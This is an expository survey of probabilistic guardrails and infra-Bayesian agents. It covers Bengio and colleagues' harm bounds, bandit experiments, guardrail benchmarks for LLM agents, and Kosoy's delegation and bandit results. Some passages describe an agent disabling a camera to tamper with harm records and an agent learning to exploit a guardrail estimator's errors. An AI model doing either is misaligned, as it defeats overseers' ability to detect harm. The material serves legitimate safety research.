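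They illustrate the problem with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions gives everyone an equal vote, which works well if the majority agrees with the member who is right. But if nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 9.9%, so a guardrail that uses the average with a threshold of C = 0.1 allows the action. If the tenth member is right, that action has a 90% chance of causing harm.

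A guardrail that uses the highest of the ten predictions can't underestimate the harm, because one of them is correct. However, like the unanimity rule, it also blocks the action when any of the other nine predicts enough harm, even if that prediction is wrong. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues take plausibility into account in one of two ways, depending on how the data arise.

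### Independent data: plausibility times harm

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the prediction of the theory with the highest product as its estimate. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and predict harm with probabilities of 2%, 30% and 80%. The products are 0.012, 0.09 and 0.08, so the estimate is 30%, compared with a posterior average of about 18%.

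Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm from some point on. As data accumulate, the true theory eventually has more weight than any other. If the guardrail then selects a different theory, that theory has a higher product despite its lower weight, so it must predict more harm than the true one.

The theorem doesn't show when this point arrives. In the example above, the estimate is far too low if the third theory is true. The theorem also requires that no two theories assign the same probabilities to all observations, which rules out pairs like "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" when the data can't distinguish them. Under these conditions, the posterior average also converges to the true probability of harm, although it may do so from below.

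The product rule can also be extremely cautious about safe actions. In the running example, hypotheses with 99% of the weight predict no harm, so their products are zero. Any hypothesis that predicts some harm has a positive product, so the guardrail selects one of these and blocks the action, as it would under the unanimity rule. If the true probability of harm is one in a million instead of zero, a theory that predicts certain harm can still determine the estimate until its weight falls below about one in a million.

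### Any data: the highest harm in the plausible set

An agent's observations depend on its own actions, so they are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the imitator's plausible set, with the same threshold α, and take the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

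true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted in the plausible set

for every action at every time. The true theory stays in the set with this probability, as the true policy did for the imitator, and its own prediction can't exceed the highest one in the set.

The estimate is the upper probability of harm over all mixtures of the plausible theories, which equals one minus the lower probability of safety. Blocking actions based on this estimate therefore follows the same worst-case rule.

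Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't require the plausible set. It takes the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and divides it by δw. With w = 1/1,024 and δ = 0.05, this multiplies the product by 20,480. Even when the true theory has nearly all the posterior weight, an action with a true harm probability of one in 100,000 gets a bound of about 0.2, so the guardrail blocks it at C = 0.1. The plausible set gives a much more useful bound, but they point out that it is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

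### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each randomly set to 0 or 1. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its features and a hidden vector of ten random 0s and 1s have a 1. Each reward also includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

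If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected mean reward of the best arm, about 4. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. This is meant to represent cases where something like profit conflicts with safety.

The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden vectors and updates them after each reward. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with a higher expected reward. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if the guardrail blocks all ten arms. There is no mentor to ask. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes for different values of C.

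| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Product rule | About as cautious as the plausible set with low α |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, with few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths, sometimes the reverse |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Rarely blocks anything, with frequent deaths |
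| Posterior average | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| True probability of harm | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |

The last guardrail "cheats" by using the hidden vector, but it still allows many deaths at C = 0.1 because C limits the risk of each action, not of the whole episode. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion in about 93% of episodes. To keep the risk over 25 actions to 5%, C would have to be about 0.002. The plausible-set guardrail also limits only the risk of each separate action, although its guarantee holds for the agent's whole lifetime.

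Raising α increases the agent's reward up to a point, because the guardrail allows more of the profitable arms. At C = 0.1, the reward falls when α is high, because many episodes end in an early explosion.

### Why the low-α guardrail blocks so much

The true vector has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10^−5. With α this small, the plausible set initially contains all 1,024 vectors, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward and an arm's mean reward equals its number of features. An arm with a mean of 2 explodes about 2% of the time and an arm with a mean of 3 more than 10% of the time, so at C = 0.1 the guardrail allows only arms with at most two features.

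Only about one arm in 18 has few enough features for the cautious guardrail to allow it at the start. In roughly 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, so the episode ends before the agent acts. A guardrail that uses the posterior average initially allows arms with up to four features, and more than 99% of episodes have at least one such arm.

The agent learns little from the arms that the cautious guardrail allows. The rewards from an arm with two features carry no information about the other eight, so it remains just as plausible that all eight add reward. The guardrail blocks the arms that could provide this information. The product rule has the same problem, because when all the weights are equal, the theory that predicts the most harm has the highest product.

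These results show no clear advantage for the plausible set over the posterior average. Where the posterior average caused frequent deaths, a smaller C prevented them. But the experiment was very favourable to the posterior average, because the hidden vectors were drawn from the agent's own prior. Among actions to which the average assigns a 5% risk, about 5% explode. The plausible set is supposed to help when the prior is wrong, which the experiment didn't test. If the agent had given the true vector a prior weight of one in a million instead of 1/1,024, the average could have been badly misleading, and the guarantee would have required α below 5 × 10^−8.

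### How often the bound held

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues had the agent choose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. They measured how often the highest harm probability in the plausible set was an upper bound on the true probability of harm. In theory, the bound should hold with a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α. This is 95% for α = 4.9 × 10^−5, but for α above about 0.001 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theory guarantees.

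The harm estimate can be high enough even when the plausible set omits the true theory. In a rough calculation with α = 0.01, the set initially holds only 100 of the 1,024 equally weighted vectors, so the true vector has only about a 10% chance of being included if ties are broken at random. But for an arm with five features, there is a 96% chance that all five add to the reward under at least one of the 100 vectors. Such a vector predicts at least as much harm as the true one does.

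For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The bound still held often overall because it held for less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. A designer who chose α by checking how often the bound held on average could easily pick a value that fails on the actions the guardrail is meant to block.

### Harm and recorded harm

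Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that could tamper with the evidence of harm. Suppose two theories make the same predictions, except that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when someone or something records harm. As long as the recording works, harm occurs exactly when it is recorded, so no observation can change the ratio of the theories' weights. If the recording fails, for example because a camera is disabled, the data show no harm even when harm occurs. The data then match the theory about records, and the theory about actual harm loses weight.

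Suppose the theory about records has 99% of the weight and the theory about actual harm has 1%. The agent proposes to disable the camera, which counts as harm under the second theory but not under the first. The posterior average probability of harm is 1%, so a guardrail based on it allows the action at C = 0.1. A plausible set with α = 0.005 includes both theories, so a guardrail that uses the most cautious theory in the set blocks the action.

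As α approaches zero, the probability that both theories stay in the set until the first recording failure approaches 1. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the theory about actual harm treats tampering as harmful. The pessimistic agent avoided unprecedented disasters for much the same reason. After a failure, the false records count as evidence against the theory about actual harm, even though it predicted the problem, and it may drop out of the set.

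### Excessive caution

The plausible set can't be limited to theories that block harmful actions. A theory might match every record so far but predict that restarting a particular server, which nobody has ever done, would be a disaster. Until someone restarts the server, the data can't refute this theory either. If its prior weight is as high as that of the theory about actual harm, any α low enough to block the tampering also blocks the restart.

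The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit an arbitrarily large data set, with no bound on how much this would hamper the agent. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, like the one Cohen and Hutter's agent uses. This would bring back the large number of deferrals, because the mentor would have to demonstrate every kind of action that some plausible theory forbids.

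The other problems are mostly computational. In the bandit, the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly because there are only 1,024 theories. For realistic tasks, Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for a cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. A full theory of the evidence may be too large to handle, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They would also need to turn safety rules written in ordinary language into events with probabilities.

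Errors in these estimates may be more serious for a worst-case guardrail than for one that averages across theories. If the search misses the one plausible theory that predicts a disaster, the guardrail allows the action, and it blocks a safe action if a network wrongly estimates a high probability of harm under a single plausible theory. The agent might also learn to propose actions that exploit the estimator's mistakes.

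In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more computing power would help, because the estimates could converge to the true posterior even with finite data. This would reduce the approximation error but not the dependence on the prior.

### Later guardrails

LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio works, has continued to develop guardrails of this general kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its more recent design, which replaces the search for the most cautious plausible theory with a single predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with abstaining. For example, if the predicted probability of harm is 1% after abstaining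 and 2% after answering, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. Unlike a fixed cutoff C, this rule accounts for the fact that abstaining can also be dangerous.

This is closer to the posterior rule than to the worst-case rule. The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor which systematically underestimates harm. It shows this is unlikely if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't favour them. Safety here is relative to the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. A prior that gives too little weight to a true warning could therefore make this guardrail wrong, just as it could make the posterior average wrong in the bandit.

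LawZero's research page lists no large-scale test of the cautious-theory guardrail. The closest evidence comes from guardrails for language-model agents. These guardrails use a model to predict an action's consequences, but they do not place a prior over theories or take the worst case across them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents without predictions to agents whose actions a guardrail could block and send back for revision. The table shows the scores without and with blocking for office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks.

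| Agent | Digital tasks: following safety rules | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents follow the safety rules more closely on digital tasks, but three of them completed less of their work. On household tasks, safe success rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens on digital tasks and three times as many on household tasks.

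The predictors were often accurate overall even though they missed many of the risky actions, because most actions were harmless. Using the highest harm predicted by several different models would presumably catch more of the risky actions, but it would also block more harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this approach.

They also found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. The agents may have benefited partly from having to reconsider their actions, regardless of the warning's content. A fair test of a cautious guardrail would therefore have to compare it with one that interrupts the agent equally often but at random, and with the posterior average at the same coverage.

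## Infra-Bayesian agents: a prior over credal sets

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent, the imitator and the guardrail all assume realizability. Demski objected that, for the imitator, this might require an exact copy of a person's brain. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed the *infra-Bayesianism* framework to try to avoid the assumption. Each hypothesis is a credal set that fixes some regularities of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent has an ordinary prior over these hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one.

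### Why the true hypothesis doesn't fit

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. The agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must require less computation than the agent itself. A world that contains the agent, or other agents as complex as it is, requires more computation, so none of its hypotheses can describe that world exactly. A Bayesian agent is therefore falsely certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute. A broader prior over hypotheses of the same kind doesn't help, because their average is another distribution that the agent can compute, with a definite probability for everything.

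This does more harm in some worlds than in others. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening part of Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, considers a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and treats all biases as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, its prediction approaches one half, which is the best it can do with these hypotheses.

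But suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 31 tosses, 21 of them heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. It favours heads for the first 11 of them. After all 32, it gives tails a probability of about 2/3, but the next 64 tosses are all heads. More data never fix this, because none of the learner's hypotheses comes close to the truth.

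### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy gives the example of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, E, that every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution under which this is certain. The odd-numbered bits could be coin tosses, the binary digits of π or a sequence that no computer could produce, and E would still be correct.

To evaluate a plan, the agent finds its lower expectation under each hypothesis and averages the results using the prior weights w_i:

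value of a plan = Σ w_i × (lowest expected payoff of the plan over credal set i)

Suppose the agent gives a weight of one half to E and one half to F, the hypothesis that all the bits are independent fair coin tosses. F's credal set contains just one distribution. Someone offers the agent bets that each pay 2 if a particular bit is 0 and lose 1 if it is 1.

| Bet | Lower expectation under E | Expectation under F | Value |
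|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 2 is 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Bit 3 is 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the bet on bit 2 and declines the bet on bit 3, because E's credal set includes distributions under which bit 3 is certain to be 1. A Bayesian who filled the gap in E by treating the odd-numbered bits as fair coin tosses would expect to gain 0.5 from either hypothesis and would take both bets.

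The agent could also combine the hypotheses into a single credal set. This set contains every distribution the agent can get by picking one from each hypothesis's set and averaging them using the prior weights. Applying the worst-case rule to the combined set gives the same values. The ε-contamination sets from the second section have this form, with a weight of 1 − ε on the base prior and ε on a hypothesis whose credal set contains every distribution.

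Gelb illustrates the benefit of leaving things open with a bet against Omega, a very good predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega asks one, and the other player can answer or decline. A right answer earns 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes his answer has no effect on the truth, expects to gain 0.05 per round, so he plays. But he has only one chance in four of being right about both questions, and Omega asks him one he will get wrong whenever it can, so he loses an average of 0.475 per round.

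Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that allows any relationship between Omega's choice and the true answers. Every way of answering then has a negative lower expectation, so she declines. She would also decline if someone picked the questions by tossing a coin, and would then forgo 0.05 per round. She would avoid this loss if she gave enough prior weight to a hypothesis on which the choice is random.

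### Keeping to a plan as evidence arrives

An agent could work out a complete plan at the start and then follow it. If it instead revises its beliefs as it goes, the obvious method of conditioning each distribution in the set separately can make it abandon a good plan.

This happened in the earlier example of dilation, where the learner hears only whether a fair coin toss matched an independent event of unknown probability p. Acting yields 3 on heads and −1 on tails, and deferring yields 0. Acting after either message has an expected value of +1 for every p, but the learner defers if it conditions on the message.

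If a value of p makes acting a bad idea after a match, the same value makes it a good idea after a mismatch. Conditioning loses this connection because it lets the worst case use a different p for each message. The infra-Bayesian update preserves it by turning each distribution into a pair (m, b). The *measure* m is the part of the distribution that agrees with the observation, not rescaled to total 1. The *offset* b is the expected payoff from the branches that didn't occur.

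After a match, m gives heads a weight of p/2 and tails a weight of (1 − p)/2. If the agent would have acted after a mismatch, then

b = 3(1 − p)/2 − p/2 = 1.5 − 2p

All these quantities are linear in p, so the agent needs to check only the two extremes.

| After a match | p = 0 | p = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of heads and tails in m | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | |
| Offset b | 1.5 | −0.5 | |
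| Act | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Defer | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent therefore acts, as it planned to. This property is called *dynamic consistency*, which means that if one way of continuing looks better than another after the update, it also looked better from the start.

Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's payoffs and on what it would have done on the other branches, as Kosoy points out on AXRP. If the agent had planned to defer after a mismatch, b would be 0 for every p. Acting after a match would then have a worst case of −0.5, so the agent would defer. "Always act" and "always defer" are both consistent with their own updates, although "always act" has a value of 1 and "always defer" has a value of 0. The update keeps an agent following its plan, but the agent still has to find a good plan.

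Kosoy illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. An agent that conditions on heads considers only the $100 loss and refuses. With an offset, paying is worth −$50 + $500,000 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays.

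The offset also changes the result under ε-contamination. In the second section, a learner with ε = 0.05 and a base posterior of 0.99 deferred once the data had eliminated 99% of the base weight. Suppose each of 100 equally likely observations leaves the learner in this position. If it conditions, it always defers and gets 0. Always acting has a value of 0.95 × 0.90 − 0.05 × 9, or about +0.41, and the infra-Bayesian agent sticks to that plan. The open hypothesis can contribute a loss of 9 only once across all the branches, whereas a learner that conditions counts that loss again on each one.

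These updates use a general object called an *infradistribution*, which is a closed, convex set of pairs (m, b) that satisfies a few technical conditions. The value of a payoff function is the minimum, over all pairs in the set, of b plus the function's expected value under m. Payoffs in the formal theory lie between 0 and 1, so b is never negative. Rescaling after each update ensures that a constant payoff of 0 has value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which each m is a probability distribution and each b is 0. Updating a credal set usually turns it into a more general infradistribution.

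Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition, which treats an infradistribution as a rule that assigns a value to every payoff function. Under an ordinary probability distribution, the value of an average of two payoff functions equals the average of their values, but under an infradistribution it can also be higher. If a coin's bias is completely unknown, a bet that pays 1 on heads and a bet that pays 1 on tails each have a value of 0, but holding half of each guarantees 0.5.

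The agent also updates the weights on the hypotheses. It multiplies each weight by the value under that hypothesis when the observed branch pays 1, minus the value when it pays 0, with the payoffs on the other branches held fixed. For a single distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In the example with bits, each even-numbered bit that turns out to be 0 doubles the odds of E against F. An odd-numbered bit has no definite probability under E, so its effect on the odds depends on the payoffs on the other branch. If the payoff on the observed branch doesn't affect the value under a hypothesis, the weight on that hypothesis becomes zero.

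### What the agent can expect to learn

An ordinary Bayesian agent tries to do nearly as well as if it had known the true hypothesis. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* extends this idea to credal sets. A policy's *infra-regret* under a hypothesis is the highest lower expectation that any policy achieves under that hypothesis, minus the policy's own lower expectation. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some family of policies has infra-regret that tends to zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives increasing weight to the distant future. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every hypothesis in it positive probability, an agent that maximises the lower expectation averaged over the prior will learn the class.

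Suppose the true distribution belongs to the credal set of some hypothesis but isn't itself a hypothesis. The agent's true expected payoff is then at least its lower expectation under that hypothesis. In the long run, the agent therefore gets at least the best payoff that anyone could guarantee by knowing only that hypothesis. If the credal sets of several hypotheses contain the true distribution, this holds for each of them, so the most informative one gives the highest guarantee.

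Suppose the agent bets on each bit in turn, on the same terms as before, but can bet on 1 instead of 0. If the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered ones follow an uncomputable pattern, knowing E guarantees 2 for each even-numbered bit and nothing for the others, an average of 1 per bit. The agent can expect to do at least this well in the long run. Someone who knew the whole sequence would earn 2 per bit, but the agent has no such guarantee. The same is true if every odd-numbered bit is 1 but none of the agent's hypotheses includes this pattern.

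Under some hypotheses, no policy can guarantee a useful result. An agent can learn a coin's unknown bias and bet accordingly if the bias stays fixed, but if the bias can change arbitrarily before every toss, past tosses don't help predict the next one. An agent that never bets then has zero infra-regret, but only because no policy can guarantee a profit.

### How much the prior still matters

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then a weighted average of these worst cases. This reduces to the posterior rule if every credal set contains a single distribution, and to the unanimity rule if one hypothesis has all the prior weight and rules out nothing in the version space.

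This removes the need for a prior over whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but the agent's decisions still depend on its prior over hypotheses. In the example with bits, the agent declines the bet on bit 3 when E has a weight of one half but takes it when the weight is below one third. Ingrid plays against Omega if she puts a weight below about 9.5% on the hypothesis that Omega can choose the question freely and the rest on the hypothesis that the question is chosen at random. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether these weights should be above or below the cutoffs.

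Long-run guarantees also depend on the weights. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the infra-regret averages 0.001 over the prior, it is at most 0.01 under a hypothesis with a weight of 10%. For a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million, the same calculation gives a limit of 1,000, which guarantees nothing because the regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

The averaging makes the agent less cautious than Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Suppose 99% of the weight in the running example is on hypotheses under which acting is certainly safe, and 1% is on a hypothesis that leaves open whether it is safe. Acting has a value of 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90, the same as under the posterior rule, so the infra-Bayesian agent acts. With a high enough β, Cohen and Hutter's agent would include the 1% hypothesis in its set and give it as much influence as any other.

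Designers could start with a simplicity prior over detailed hypotheses that take too much computation to use, and replace each hypothesis with a credal set that contains it and is easier to work with. The weights would depend on the choice of programming language, as they usually do with simplicity priors. Designers could also use a set of priors over the credal sets and take the worst case over that set as well. This would reduce the dependence on any one prior, but they would have to decide how wide to make the set, as in robust Bayesian analysis.

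### Is it sensible to plan for the worst case?

Infra-Bayesian agents would be useless if they chose plans by their worst possible outcomes, because worst cases can be very different from typical ones. Anyone might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be silly to choose a plan for the afternoon by how well it would turn out in that case.

The usual reply is that the agent is pessimistic only about what it can't learn. If its prior includes a hypothesis under which strokes are rare, it can learn this and plan accordingly. A hypothesis under which anything could happen has little influence because nearly every plan has the same terrible worst case under it, so it adds the same amount to the value of each of those plans and doesn't change their order.

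Such a hypothesis matters only if some action would still be worth something in the worst case. Suppose the agent gives it a weight of 5%, and calling home guarantees a payoff of 0.1 in that worst case. The call then adds 0.005 to the value of the plan. If it lowers the payoff by 0.01 under the remaining hypotheses, which have a weight of 95%, it subtracts 0.0095, so the agent doesn't call. It would call if the payoff fell by only 0.005. This seems reasonable enough, and the possibility of a stroke doesn't seem to dominate the agent's decisions.

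Repetition also makes the worst-case rule less likely to stop the agent from acting. The agent with equal weights on E and F declined a single bet on an odd-numbered bit. If it can make 1,000 such bets in a row, it does better to start betting and stop if its total losses reach 10. Under E, it loses at most 10. Under F, it expects to win nearly 500. The plan has a value of about +240, so the agent takes bets that it would decline individually.

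The lowest expectation also has an advantage over, say, the highest, because it is a guaranteed minimum if the truth lies in the credal set.

I think of the reply's weak point as lying elsewhere, in decisions that the agent makes only once.

The agent can try out a bet and stop when it loses, but this doesn't work for an action whose failure is permanent. If no hypothesis with much weight settles whether such an action is safe, the agent has to rely on its prior or ask someone.

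### Adding deferral

The basic rule has no provision for asking. Designers could add "ask the mentor" to the agent's actions, but the agent would judge it by its lower expectation, like any other action. If a hypothesis leaves the mentor's behaviour open, asking could turn out as badly as acting under that hypothesis, so the hypotheses need to include some assumption about the mentor.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, works out such an assumption for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses. The aim is to avoid *traps*, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose that in one possible world, action a earns 1 at every step and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever, while in another the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both. Replacing hypotheses with credal sets doesn't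 solve this problem, which arises even when the agent's hypotheses include the true one.

Kosoy's agent can *delegate* a step to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. Each of its N hypotheses combines a fully specified world, with finitely many states, and a policy for the advisor. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must

- never take an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and
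- take an optimal long-term action with a probability above some ε in every state.

The advisor doesn't have to perform well. If every action is safe, an advisor who picks at random meets both conditions for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated could therefore avoid every trap and still earn much less than it should.

The agent starts with equal weights on its hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule, discarding any whose weight falls below a threshold η. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and follows the optimal policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every surviving hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If so, the agent acts, since the advisor never enters a trap and the action is therefore safe under all of them. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. This applies the unanimity rule to a plausible set,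 but requires only that the action be safe under every hypothesis, not that it be optimal.

Delegations are informative. When the agent delegates, the hypothesis it is following gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking the proposed action, while at least one other surviving hypothesis gives a probability of zero. The advisor's choice helps to distinguish them. Up to a constant factor, the number of delegations is therefore around

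(ln N / η) × (1/ε + number of actions)

By the martingale bound, the probability that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis is at most ηN. With 100 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and η = 10^−4, this probability is at most 1%, and the formula gives about 920,000 delegations. Raising η tenfold would cut the delegations to about 92,000 but raise the bound on the probability to 10%.

If the designers adjust η to the agent's planning horizon, the share of reward the agent loses tends to zero as the horizon grows, and the number of delegations grows only as the horizon's fourth root. Planning 10,000 times further ahead thus requires about ten times as many delegations. Both bounds grow at least as fast as N^1.5, so they scale less favourably with N than with the horizon.

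Kosoy's algorithm assumes realizability for both the world and the advisor, the assumption that infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid. If its hypotheses were credal sets, the same check would require an action to be safe under every distribution in every surviving set. If a surviving hypothesis left part of the world unspecified, the agent would delegate whenever that part might contain a trap. Watching the advisor longer would not resolve what the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

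## What infra-Bayesian learners have been shown to achieve

The guarantees in the previous section apply in the long run but don't show how long that is. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves finite bounds for a simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions called *arms*. The arms' credal sets never change, so no choice can permanently reduce what the learner can get.

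### Competing with a guaranteed value

Each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of outcome distributions. In each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's true credal set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary can use the chosen arm and everything that has happened so far to make its choice. The learner knows the reward for each outcome, but not which hypothesis is true.

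An arm's *guaranteed value* is its lower expected reward under the true hypothesis. Regret is the infra-regret from the previous section, summed over T rounds, so the benchmark is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. This is a modest benchmark. If one arm guarantees 0.4 and another guarantees 0.3, a learner that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if the second arm would have yielded a reward of 0.7 every time.

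Kosoy uses traffic lights to illustrate the problem. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and each route crosses a third road at its own set of lights. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, so a hypothesis fixes the expected total and leaves the split unspecified. The learner sets the lights each day and tries to minimise waiting time. If both crossings use the same timings, the total wait doesn't depend on the split, so the adversary can't lengthen it by choosing a different split.

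Standard methods don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandit methods assume that each arm has a fixed reward distribution. Adversarial bandit methods need either a small number of arms or a reward that depends on the arm in a regular way. The reward might not be regular here, because drivers might change their behaviour abruptly when a red light exceeds some length.

### Optimistic about hypotheses, pessimistic within them

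Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeatedly plays the best arm under that hypothesis. Suppose the surviving hypotheses have guaranteed values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the first one's arm yields an average reward of 0.8 or more, the learner has no regret, because the true guaranteed value can't be higher than 0.8. If the arm keeps averaging 0.7, the first hypothesis must be wrong, because every distribution in its credal set has an expected reward of at least 0.8. So the adversary can't make the learner incur regret for long without giving it the evidence to drop the hypothesis.

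The learner stays with an arm until the average outcome allows it to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T / S + C · D_Z²

Average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. C is the range of possible rewards. The table explains the other parameters and gives Kosoy's lower bounds, which show how fast any bound of this form must grow.

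| Parameter | What it measures | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimension of the space of hypotheses | In proportion to D_Z |
| D_W | Number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome | None known |
| S | How sharply the solutions of these equations cut the edge of the set of possible outcomes | Nearly as fast as 1/√S |
| R | How unevenly scaled the equations are | At least as fast as R^(1/3) |

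S matters because a small error in an equation can move its solutions far if they barely touch the edge of the possible outcomes. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is still large. For ordinary linear bandits, for example, Kosoy's bound grows with the square of the dimension, while an earlier algorithm achieves linear growth.

The constants are also large. In a repeated zero-sum game where each player has two moves, Kosoy's parameter values give a bound that exceeds the largest possible regret until the players have played more than ten trillion rounds. An adversarial bandit algorithm has a much better bound for this game. The new algorithm is mainly useful where the older ones don't apply, or where hypotheses are easy to tell apart. If an over-optimistic hypothesis always predicts average outcomes at least a distance g from any that the true one allows, regret grows only with the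 logarithm of T, divided by g.

### Equations and inequalities

The bound requires each hypothesis to define its credal sets with equations, such as "trips to the beach and cinema add up to 0.6 on average". Inequalities such as "at least 0.6" can make learning much harder.

One of Kosoy's lower bounds shows why. In the limiting case, an outcome y is a point in a ball, and each hypothesis is that u·y is at most ½ for a particular direction u. An arm is a direction x, and its reward is x·y. The best arm, −u, guarantees a reward of at least −½. For any arm more than 60° away from −u, the adversary can return y = −x. The learner then gets −1 and learns only that the best arm isn't within 60° of the one it tried. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in a million is that close to a given arm, so the learner could need more than a million attempts. In d dimensions, regret grows at least as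 fast as T^((d−3)/(d−1)), an exponent that approaches 1 as d increases.

This is a serious limitation for a learner that has to decide whether to act, because "this action is safe at least 90% of the time" is an inequality. Kosoy notes that simple examples with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor bounds for similar reasons. If the learner observes only whether an action was safe, a hypothesis defined by equations can either fix the probability of safety exactly or leave it completely open. It can't restrict the probability to a range, such as 0.85 to 0.95, unless the learner also observes something else.

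### Which cases a computer can handle

Kosoy's analysis does not account for computing time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study the same problem under a new name. They ask when a learner can keep its regret low in polynomial time, meaning that its computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds.

They find an efficient learner for one case, where arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome y for an arm x by equations of the form

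Cy + Bx + d = 0

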